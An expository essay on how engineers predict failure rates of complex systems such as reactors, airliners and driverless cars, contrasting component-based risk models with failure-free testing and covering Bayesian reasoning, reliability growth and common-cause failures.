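# Predicting the accident risk of complex systems from their parts or from their record

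## Two ways to predict how often a system will fail

Reliability engineers and risk analysts try to predict how often complex systems such as reactors, airliners, spacecraft and driverless cars will have accidents. There are two basic ways to do this. An analyst can build a clear-box model by breaking the system down into its parts, finding out how often each part fails, and calculating how often those failures will combine to cause an accident. Or the analyst can make a black-box measurement by running the whole system under realistic conditions and counting the failures, without examining its parts.

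Both methods are common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps clear-box models of the country's commercial reactors. Its analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), listing the possible accident sequences and calculating the probability of each. A manufacturer makes a black-box measurement when it runs a batch of devices until some break. The two methods can produce very different estimates for the same machine, and for some machines both estimates are of little use.

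### Rates, demands and exposure

An accident rate is the expected number of accidents per unit of exposure. Exposure is how much the system is used, measured in hours, miles, flights, reactor-years or tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that dangerous failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. An hourly rate measured on long-haul jets would understate the hourly risk of the same equipment on short flights.

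Some equipment, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, does nothing until something else goes wrong. The useful figure for it is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called on. Many machines need both this probability and a failure rate per hour of running. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) compiles failure records from US nuclear plants for 2006 to 2020. Standby motor-driven pumps failed to start 227 times in 410,593 demands. Pumps that did start failed 31 times in 378,369 hours of first-hour running, and 92 times in about 19.2 million hours of running after that. The hourly failure rate was about 17 times as high in the first hour as afterward, a difference that a single failure rate for the pumps would hide.

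A system's failure rate also depends on its operating profile, which is the mix of conditions and inputs it meets in use and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same computer operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, nobody could calculate a program's reliability under one profile from tests under another. A count of past failures therefore applies to a new case only if the old and new cases are alike enough to share a failure rate, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability.

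### A pump and its backup

A system might have two of those standby pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Ma and colleagues put the average probability that one fails to start at 5.88 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,700. (This is slightly higher than the raw ratio of failures to demands because they fitted a distribution that lets the probability vary between plants.) If the two pumps fail independently, the clear-box method squares 5.88 × 10⁻⁴ to get about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one double failure in 2.9 million demands. This takes a minute and can be done before anyone builds the pair.

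The black-box method is to call on many pairs of pumps and count the times that neither pump starts. The records cover 1,311 pumps, each of which faced about 21 demands a year. Arranged in pairs, those pumps would face about 13,700 paired demands a year. If the multiplication is right, the average wait for a double failure among them would be about 210 years.

Now suppose that one pump failure in twenty (an invented figure) comes from something that disables both pumps at once, such as a flooded room or a maintenance crew using the wrong lubricant. The pair then fails about 85 times as often as the multiplication predicts, and the count would show a double failure about every two and a half years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The count includes such failures even if nobody anticipated them, but the calculation leaves them out unless the analyst adds them.

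Calculation can estimate the frequency of events far too rare to wait for, but it depends on completeness: the model must include all the accident sequences that matter. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of NRC training slides, lists sabotage, design errors, and operators taking a wrong action (rather than omitting a right one) among the known problems for completeness. Counting failures doesn't require a list of accident sequences, but it is slow and gives no figure for a design that hasn't been built.

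### Wear and design faults

Pumps fail partly because their bearings wear out, but computer programs have no parts that wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli sharply distinguish physical failures from design faults. Physical failure happens when hardware wears out, breaks, or is affected by something in its surroundings, such as an electromagnetic field. A design fault is in the system from the start and stays until somebody removes it, but it causes a failure only under certain conditions.

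On this view, it is slightly odd to speak of software's reliability, since a program either matches its specification or does not. The randomness comes from the program's inputs. A control program may receive 10 to 100 sets of inputs every second, and occasionally one contains a combination that the program handles wrongly. Butler and Finelli show that if the chance of failure per input stays constant, the failures can follow the same mathematics as random breakdowns. A program that takes ten inputs a second and mishandles one in a billion will fail about once every 28,000 hours, or a little over three years, if it runs continuously.

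Software differs from hardware in how engineers can guard against failures and test for them. A second pump protects against a worn bearing in the first, but a second copy of a program, given the same input, produces the same wrong answer. A mechanical engineer can often test a part well beyond its normal load and infer that it will be safe at ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no comparable scale of stress, because a tiny change in input can make a right result wrong. They also cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

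All of this applies beyond software, although engineers encounter it most often in software. Littlewood and Strigini reject the suggestion to "build it in hardware instead". If a job needs a complicated program, a purely hardware version will be about as complicated and as likely to contain mistakes. The usual calculations for redundant hardware leave out such mistakes.

### Chance and ignorance

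Any statement about failure rates mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which the NRC slides illustrate with a safety relief valve. How many times a given valve will operate before it fails is partly a matter of chance, which analysts call aleatory uncertainty. Analysts may also not know the valve's true failure rate, which is epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot say how many heads will come up in the next ten tosses, and someone with an unfamiliar coin also doesn't know whether it is fair.

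More data make the estimate of a failure rate more precise. The slides give industry figures for explosive valves, which failed 3 times in 713 trials, and for emergency diesel generators, which failed 214 times in 75,452. The raw rates are similar, at about 0.4% and 0.3%, but they don't show how much less certain the valve estimate is. A standard calculation that assumes almost nothing about the rate beforehand gives a 90% range of roughly 0.15% to 1% for the valves and 0.25% to 0.32% for the generators.

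Statisticians express such ignorance as a spread of probability over the possible rates, called the prior before the evidence is considered and the posterior afterward. Suppose an engineer's experience with similar valves is equivalent to one failure in 1,000 trials, and a new valve then works 1,000 times in a row. Pooling the two gives a best estimate of one failure in 2,000. An engineer who started with the equivalent of one failure in a million trials would barely change that estimate after the same test. With little data, the posterior depends mostly on the prior, so it matters where the prior came from.

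Large amounts of data don't remove all uncertainty either. Ma and colleagues had data from more than 400,000 demands, but their 5th and 95th percentiles for a standby pump's failure to start are about 1 in 9,200 and 1 in 720. Most of that range comes from differences between plants, so pooling their data gives a good average for the industry but a much weaker prediction for any one plant. In its guidance, the NRC also distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about the model's form and about what it leaves out. More pump records help with the numbers but do little to account for an accident sequence missing from the model.

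### Why the required rates are so low

Civil aviation's best-known safety requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a strict limit is reasonable. If a critical system has a catastrophic failure rate of one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a 30-year life. The figure is correct if each aircraft flies about nine hours a day. An airliner has many critical systems, so the probability of a failure in at least one of them is higher.

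The target is based on the accident rate of the 1970s, which Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts at roughly four per million hours worldwide, from all causes. If a tenth of those accidents involved aircraft systems, the systems accounted for four accidents per ten million hours, and the objective became fewer than one. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this allowance is then divided equally among the failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Assuming a large aircraft has 100 of them, each gets 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both the tenth and the hundred are round assumptions, so the one-in-a-billion figure is not a measurement.

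The requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, also made a large exception for software faults, which nobody knew how to quantify to that level.

Littlewood and Strigini mention an even stricter requirement from another field, a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor used in urban trains. They also note that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. The required failure rate depends on how many copies of the system will run, for how long, and what they replace.

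Butler and Finelli sort failure rates into three bands, which help keep track of the rates each method can establish. Low reliability means more than one failure per 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous running. Moderate reliability ranges from that rate down to one failure per ten million hours, or about 1,100 years. Ultra-high reliability means failures are rarer still. The aviation accident rate of the 1970s, four per million hours, falls in the moderate band, and flying worldwide produces enough accidents to measure it. The maximum rate allowed for a single failure condition is 4,000 times lower, well into the ultra-high band. We can therefore have a good measurement of how often aircraft crash and still know almost nothing about how much one system contributes.

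### Systems that learn

Both methods are harder to apply to autonomous systems such as driverless cars and AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini, like Butler and Finelli, wrote about conventional programs, but several of their points apply more strongly to systems that learn their behaviour from data.

If a program is faulty when it departs from its specification, somebody must have written that specification, and nobody has a complete one for good driving or for carrying out an arbitrary request. Anyone counting failures must therefore decide case by case what counts as one. The clear-box analyst has a harder problem, because a trained neural network consists largely of numbers adjusted during training, and no handbook lists failure rates for those numbers as handbooks do for pumps.

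The operating profile is also hard to specify for systems used on roads or the internet, because no one can list everything they will meet there and the mix changes over time. A record from one city or group of users may therefore be of little use for predicting how often a system will fail in another, a problem that already applied to ordinary software in 1993.

Developers change these systems often, and the record of an old version may not apply to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. They argue that to be confident a repaired program is even as reliable as it was before the last failure, a developer has to be confident that the repair introduced no new fault. The only way they saw to get that confidence was to run the program for a long time without trouble. A developer who ships a new version every few weeks may never run any version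 for that long. The records of earlier versions would help if the versions could be treated as nearly the same, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

For software in the ultra-high band, Butler and Finelli concluded that both methods fail, because testing a black box takes too long and modelling its internal structure requires the same impractical testing. Littlewood and Strigini were only a little more hopeful. They accepted that some products are very reliable and that long service by many copies can demonstrate it, but they doubted that anyone could justify such confidence before that service. Bell's telephone switches in the United States, for instance, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Most systems are not held to one failure in a billion hours, however,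 and many are better understood than complex software, so the practical question is which systems each method predicts well, and down to what failure rates.

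## How much failure-free operation proves

The best result a black-box test can give is no failures. This result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, and the limit depends on little more than the length of the test. The rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails once a century will usually get through a year of testing without failing.

### The rule of three

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). At a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours, about 37% of 1,000-hour tests would finish without a failure, so a clean test of that length is weak evidence that the rate is lower. Only about 5% of 3,000-hour tests would be clean. The chance of a clean test falls to 5% when pt equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate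 is below p, a tester therefore needs about 3/p hours without a failure.

The same rule applies to equipment that acts on demand, counting demands instead of hours. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) say that showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, and 4,600 for 99%. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more testing, while showing a failure probability ten times lower at the same confidence level takes ten times as much.

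A single failure raises the required number of runs from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Dividing failures by runs then gives an estimated failure rate, but *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) warns that an estimate of 0.003 does not by itself settle whether the true rate is above a limit of 0.001. If the estimate comes from one failure in 333 runs, a program that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would fail at least once in more than a quarter of such tests. If it comes from 3,000 failures in a million runs, the true rate is almost certainly above the limit.

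Here, 95% confidence that the rate is below p means that if the rate were above p, a test this long would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no failures, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The probability that the rate is below p also depends on how likely a low rate was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

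### Whether the record fits the new use

Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for using the rule. The inputs must arrive with the same frequencies as in the record, the failure probability must stay constant, one run must not affect the next, and somebody must have noticed every failure.

Few records meet these conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common case in which a client wants to use an existing operating system for a critical job and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. For a limit of one failure in ten million hours, the rule of three requires only 30 million failure-free hours. But an operating system keeps information from one moment to the next, so a single "input" is everything the computer receives between start-up and shutdown. Such a sequence hardly ever repeats, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show that the new use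 will match the old one.

Even a small difference between a program's past use and its new application can make its record misleading. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the operating logs usually leave the mode out. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail, however long its record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

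Almost no real record would meet such conditions, so the rule of three is better for ruling claims out than for establishing them. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but treats them as a best case. If a claim needs more operation than anyone has recorded, even assuming that nothing ever changes, it is overoptimistic.

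### Ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. They then calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure.

| Units on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours (114,000 years) |
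| 100 | 10⁸ hours (11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours (114 years) |

Fault-tolerant computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten. One failure is also weak evidence. In their appendix, they design a test with a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement and a 1% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. The test must run until the third failure, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 units. The rule of three happens to give the same figure for a test with no failures, since it requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours across all units.

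They also found a case in which black-box testing can reach the ultra-high band. Software testing depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of hours, and some systems receive far fewer inputs than a flight-control program does. A program that acted once a day would handle only about 420 million inputs in 10¹⁰ hours. If each test took 0.1 seconds, running them all would take about 1.3 years. The same test would take about 32 years for a program that received one input an hour, and about 16 days for one that received one a month.

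Butler and Finelli did not think this would help much. A system's job determines how often it has to act, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody has to check whether each answer is right. But they were writing about real-time control, and some emergency equipment fits the favourable case much better, such as a reactor's protection system, which may act very rarely and start from the same state each time.

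*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an example from the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. The original requirement for the reactor's software-based protection system was a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. The plant also had a simpler hardware protection system, and a review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software. Regulators accepted this lower standard based on the development process and analysis of the code. Extensive testing under representative conditions later supported it with high confidence. A few thousand tests can support a requirement of 1 in 1,000, but nobody could run enough tests in real time to support the aviation figure.

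### What the tester believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini approached the clean test from the Bayesian side, asking what somebody should expect of the system afterward. They began with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate and gives every possible rate the same weight. After t₀ clean hours, the weight on each rate λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived the test. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the remaining weights gives a simple formula:

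Chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million is about 1 in 1,000. For a 95% chance of running through the next 1,000 hours, it needs 19,000 failure-free hours first.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior was unrealistic, since any real engineer would know more than it assumes. So they supposed that a system had run for 1,000 hours without failing and that an engineer now gave it an even chance of lasting another million, then worked out what the engineer must have believed before the test. In one of their solutions, the engineer had already given the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and in another the figure was 49.9%, so the test had barely raised the engineer's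 confidence.

A strong prior belief needs its own evidence. A developer might cite past successes with similar products, but such records are usually short. If an observer starts with no knowledge of how often a development method succeeds, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. Ten out of ten gives about 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the eleventh product misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones and that somebody confirmed that all ten met an ultra-high requirement.

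### Testing and fixing

When a program fails in testing, developers usually look for the fault, fix it and continue testing. Statisticians have built reliability growth models for this process, which use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become and to project further improvement. Because the program improves during testing, this might seem a faster way to establish a low failure rate than testing one unchanged version.

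Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system show that reliability grows more slowly as testing and fixing continue. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of test time, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Test time had grown about 12-fold, but the estimated mean time to failure had grown only about 3.6-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and developers remove them. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that some large systems stop improving, because a further fix is as likely to do harm as good.

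Butler and Finelli took six experimental programs and extrapolated their rates of improvement to the aviation requirement. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. A flight-control program needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend held, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the wait for the last of them would be about 340,000 years. The other five programs gave waits of between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Extrapolating eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data is unreliable, but assuming that the trend holds favours the growth model, and even then the waits are far too long for testing to be practical.

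These models do better where failures are common. Zhao and colleagues applied eight of them to 528 occasions on which human drivers took over from Waymo's driverless test cars. The predictions differed at first, but after the researchers corrected each model for its past bias, most predicted a median distance to the next takeover of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues rejected growth models as proof of very low rates of serious failure, because that proof must apply to the version after the latest change. If that change has made the system much worse, the model's estimate will not change until something fails.

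### What an update does to the record

Some engineers conclude that after any change to a system, its past record no longer counts as evidence. Chambers argues that altering one line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, invalidates every claim based on past operating hours. His example is the internet company Cloudflare, where a single bad firewall rule caused a worldwide outage on 2 July 2019.

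Restarting the count after a failure and a fix can be less cautious than keeping the record, because it discards the failure along with the successes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report a calculation that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997. It starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, so 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. Suppose the program fails on demand 4,000 and its developers fix it. If they discard the record, they need another 4,602 demands without a failure for the same 99% chance. If they keep the record, count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing, they need 9,229 demands in total, or 5,229 more.

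Neither approach protects against a fix that makes the program worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, worked on a formal argument that uses safe driving before a change to support a claim about the vehicle afterward, given assumptions about improvement. A record from before an update is therefore still evidence, but its strength depends on what the developer can show about the update.

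### Reasoning from the worst prior

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which assigns a weight to every possible failure rate. Researchers at City University in London and their collaborators developed conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors do not need one. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result among those consistent with that statement.

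In Bishop and colleagues' version, the assessor states one claim and a level of confidence in it, such as 99% confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Countless priors fit that statement. They all put 99% of the probability below 0.0005 and 1% above it, and differ only in how they spread each share. Spreading a share over several values never gives a worse answer than putting all of it on the single most damaging value, so the worst prior puts all its probability on just two values.

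Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's chance of failure per demand is at most 0.0005. Before any testing, the most pessimistic assumption consistent with this claim puts the 99% at exactly 0.0005 and the other 1% at certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.0105, some twenty times the figure in the claim. A single failure-free demand rules out certain failure. After 50 failure-free demands, a very high failure probability is no longer credible and a very low one adds little risk, so the most pessimistic value for the 1% is in between, at about 1 in 50. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most 0.000573.

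That is a large improvement for 50 tests, but most of the assurance comes from the assessor's prior confidence. By the rule of three, 50 failure-free demands alone support a failure probability no lower than 0.06. The tests have only removed the worst consequences of the assessor's 1% doubt. Without any tests, even a small doubt greatly raises the failure probability the assessor must assume. In real safety cases, Bishop and colleagues had met people who were fairly sure of a strong claim and so treated a weaker one as certain, and they wanted to check this reasoning. An assessor who believes the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that belief to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure.

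In the example, the result can't fall below 0.0005 however long the system runs without failure, because the worst prior gives no probability to lower values. Bishop and colleagues expected most experts to find this too pessimistic after a long failure-free run. They suggest that the assessor give some probability to the system having no faults at all, which may be reasonable for a simple design with some formal proof of correctness. A long enough failure-free run then brings that probability close to 1, and the estimated chance of failure keeps falling. This approach would be harder to defend for a large program that everyone expects to contain mistakes.

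The method gives much more pessimistic results once something fails. If the favourable part of the prior can sit at or near a failure rate of zero, one failure is enough to discredit it, and no later run of successes can restore it. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the assessor also state the lowest failure rate the system could plausibly have. The stated confidence still strongly affects the result. In their driverless-car example, it reduces the fatality-free distance needed to match human drivers from 476 million miles to 69 million.

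Salako and Muhammad measured how much the assumed shape of an ordinary prior can reduce the testing required. A uniform prior had led to a requirement of 4,602 failure-free demands. When they kept only a few facts about that prior and assumed the worst case for the rest, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000. With one failure, it rose from 9,229 demands in total to between about 52,000 and 63,000. The uniform prior's shape had therefore cut the failure-free requirement by a factor of about 8 to 10, even though such a prior seems to express ignorance.

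This kind of calculation is conservative only about the prior, so the statistical model and the record can still make a system look safer than it is. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one example, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring 95% confidence then requires about 10¹³ more correct decisions if the analysis accounts for the type of mistake. An analysis that records only that a failure occurred requires about a thousandth as many, so it would approve the monitor far too soon.

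They also find that if the assessor doubts independence and allows some chance that successes come in long runs, for instance because road conditions stay easy for a while, more failure-free operation first raises the worst-case confidence and then lowers it, eventually to zero. An unbroken record could mean that failures are rare or that the system has stayed in easy conditions throughout, and under the worst prior the second explanation eventually becomes more probable.

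### Cheap tests and new doubts

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits an argument the two had first made about 20 years earlier. They thought it still held, although faster and cheaper computers had made it feasible to simulate very extensive testing. Requirements had also become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one for a proposed British reactor, the EPR, needed 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, demonstrating 10⁻⁹ would take three billion failure-free demands. If each simulated demand took a tenth of a second, 100 computers could run them all in about five weeks.

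Those demands would be good evidence only if the simulator presented the program with what it would really meet and the test oracle (the means of judging the program's answers) was always correct. Littlewood and Strigini argued that as testing gets cheaper, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle come to limit how much confidence anyone can have. Repeating the tests does not remove these doubts. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a program has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault and, independently, there is a 10% chance that the test set-up cannot reveal it. After any number of clean tests, there is still about a 9% chance that the fault is there.

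Littlewood and Strigini also denied having proposed a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone could demonstrate. Other writers, including some who agreed with them, had attributed such a limit to them, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. British nuclear guidelines did cap claims for safety-critical software at 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini had shown how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given claim at a given level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether they could obtain that much. That depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They wrote that it would be absurd to claim that the same limits apply to all systems. Some nuclear protection programs could be a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control runs on huge networks of interacting software.

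## How a risk figure is calculated from the parts

If a plant has run for thirty years without an accident, its record is enough to establish, at 95% confidence, only that it has accidents less often than once in ten years. A clear-box calculation for the same plant might give a rate of one accident in 100 million years. The calculation can give a much lower rate because it uses data on the plant's parts, which fail often enough for their failures to be counted.

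*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) sets out the usual steps. Analysts first decide which outcomes they want to avoid, such as a damaged reactor or the loss of a crew. They then list the disturbances, called initiating events, that could lead to those outcomes. They use event trees and fault trees to trace how each disturbance could develop, and estimate the probability of every step from past experience and expert judgment. Finally, they rank the accident sequences by frequency, and independent experts review the work. Apostolakis, an engineer at MIT, thinks nobody should base a decision on the results without that review.

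### A small example

A hypothetical plant needs a constant supply of cooling water. Its normal supply fails once in ten years on average. Two emergency pumps, each with its own power supply, should then start, and either one can supply enough water alone for the 24 hours that repairs take. If neither delivers water, the crew can connect a fire engine, but one time in ten they will be too late.

An event tree runs forward from the loss of the normal supply. It branches on whether the emergency pumps deliver water and, if they don't, on whether the crew connect the fire engine in time. To calculate the probabilities at the first branch, the analyst draws a fault tree, which runs backward from "no water from the emergency pumps" to its causes.

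No water arrives only if both pumping lines fail, so the top of the fault tree is an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies probabilities. A single line fails if its pump does not start, or starts and later stops, or has no power. These alternatives meet at an OR gate, where the analyst adds them. (Adding counts some double failures twice, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.)

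The pump figures come from US plant records that Ma and colleagues compiled. The chance that a pump fails to start is 5.88 × 10⁻⁴, the chance that it stops in its first hour is about 0.82 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance that it stops in the next 23 hours is about 1.10 × 10⁻⁴. Adding an invented figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the power supply gives a total of 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000, for one line. If the two lines fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

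| Emergency pumps | Fire engine | Calculation (per year) | Frequency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.999999 | Once in 10 years | No damage |
| Fail | In time | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.9 | Once in 11 million years | No damage |
| Fail | Too late | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 | Once in 100 million years | Damage |

The fault tree also helps engineers decide what to improve. Each line can fail in three ways (no start, a later stop, no power), which makes nine pairs of causes that would leave the plant without pumps. Engineers call each pair a minimal cut set because the two causes together produce the failure but neither does alone. The pair in which neither pump starts contributes about 35% of the total, so making the pumps start more reliably would help most. A real PRA covers thousands of sequences, and the NRC's models use a probability distribution for each part's failure rate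 instead of a single figure.

A test would need 300 million plant-years without damage to support the bottom line of the table, by the rule of three. The pump figures are all around 1 in 10,000 or higher, and they come from 350 recorded failures. Multiplying the figures together gives the bottom line, but this is valid only if each probability takes the earlier failures into account. The one-in-ten figure for the fire engine has to be its chance of arriving late when both pumps have already failed, because a flood that stopped the pumps might also have blocked the road.

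### Three programs and a vote

Butler and Finelli examined this multiplication in a design meant to protect against software faults. Three teams each write a program to the same specification. All three run on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer, so the system fails only when at least two programs are wrong at once.

Suppose each program fails on one run in a million and runs once a second. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails together once in 10¹² runs. With three pairs and 3,600 runs an hour, the system's failure rate is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well inside the ultra-high band.

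Without independence, the same three programs could have almost any joint failure rate. If they never fail on the same input, the rate is zero. Butler and Finelli put the other extreme at about 10⁻² per hour, a million times the calculated figure, by treating every failure of any one program as a failure of the system. (This is a little harsh. Each system failure needs at least two programs to be wrong, so the true maximum is about half that.)

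The exact formula makes the difficulty plain:

P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

The formula for the system's failure probability uses the probabilities that programs fail together. Their individual failure probabilities enter only when somebody assumes independence and replaces P(1 and 2 fail) with P(1 fails) × P(2 fails). Without that assumption, the joint probabilities are not multiplied by any small factor, and none of them can be larger than the system's own failure probability. If the system is to fail less than once in a billion runs, every pair of programs must fail together less than once in a billion runs. Measuring that takes about as long as testing the complete system, which the calculation was supposed to avoid.

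Butler and Finelli saw one possible solution, a formula that calculates the joint failure rate from quantities that are easier to measure. They thought it very unlikely that anyone would find one for software, because programming errors come from human reasoning and no physical law relates one team's errors to another's. The formula would have to come from experiments on programs unreliable enough to fail together during a test, and nobody could check that it still held for much more reliable ones.

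A long test can also be misleading. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, the system would fail at a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but suppose they actually fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might well conclude that the programs were independent, even though the system would fail over 300 times as often as they had calculated. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program refuted independence, but experiments cannot confirm independence when failures are this rare.

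Butler and Finelli were more willing to accept that physical failures of hardware are independent. If engineers put redundant computers in separate boxes, with separate power supplies and good shielding, a worn-out component in one computer is unlikely to affect another. They called the assumption reasonable but said that nobody could prove or test it.

### Measuring shared causes

Redundant hardware can still fail from a common cause, as when the 2011 tsunami knocked out emergency generators at Fukushima. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-ring seals off all three new oil plugs.

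The simplest way to include such failures is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables its twin as well. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. Because Q is small, the first term is usually much larger.

The NRC's reactor models use a more detailed version with alpha factors, which give the share of failure events that involve one part, two parts and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a pair of motor-driven pumps, both pumps fail in 1.07% of the events in which at least one fails to start. Each double event contains two pump failures, so β is about 2.1%. With Q at 5.88 × 10⁻⁴, the shared-cause term is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and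 the coincidence term is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. The pair's total failure probability is about 37 times Q².

In the cooling example, this correction raises the calculated frequency of damage from once in 100 million years to about once in 7 million. Adding a third pump would hardly help in the beta-factor model, because it assumes that any single cause that disables two pumps will disable all of them.

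These figures come from measuring joint failures directly, as Butler and Finelli demanded. This is possible for pumps because about one failure event in a hundred is a double failure and the US has many reactors with similar pumps. There is no comparable population for most critical software.

Reactor operators have also become better at preventing shared failures, which leaves less data for the estimates. The NRC's database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001, about 33 a year, but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, about 3 a year. Ma, Zhang and colleagues expect the estimates to become increasingly hard to make and think a new method may be needed. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) shows that data are already scarce for the turbine-driven pumps that feed water to steam generators in an emergency. Only five US reactors have two or more of these pumps, and between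 2006 and 2020 these pumps had no joint failures and almost no single ones, so the published estimate is close to the prior. The prior matters for other equipment too. Replacing a general prior with one for the particular type of component lowered the estimates for pumps by 10% to 70%.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 even though it carried two guidance units in case one failed, as Hatanaka recounts in *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems*. Both units ran the same software and shut down with the same error. The faulty section of the software did nothing useful after lift-off. The developers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

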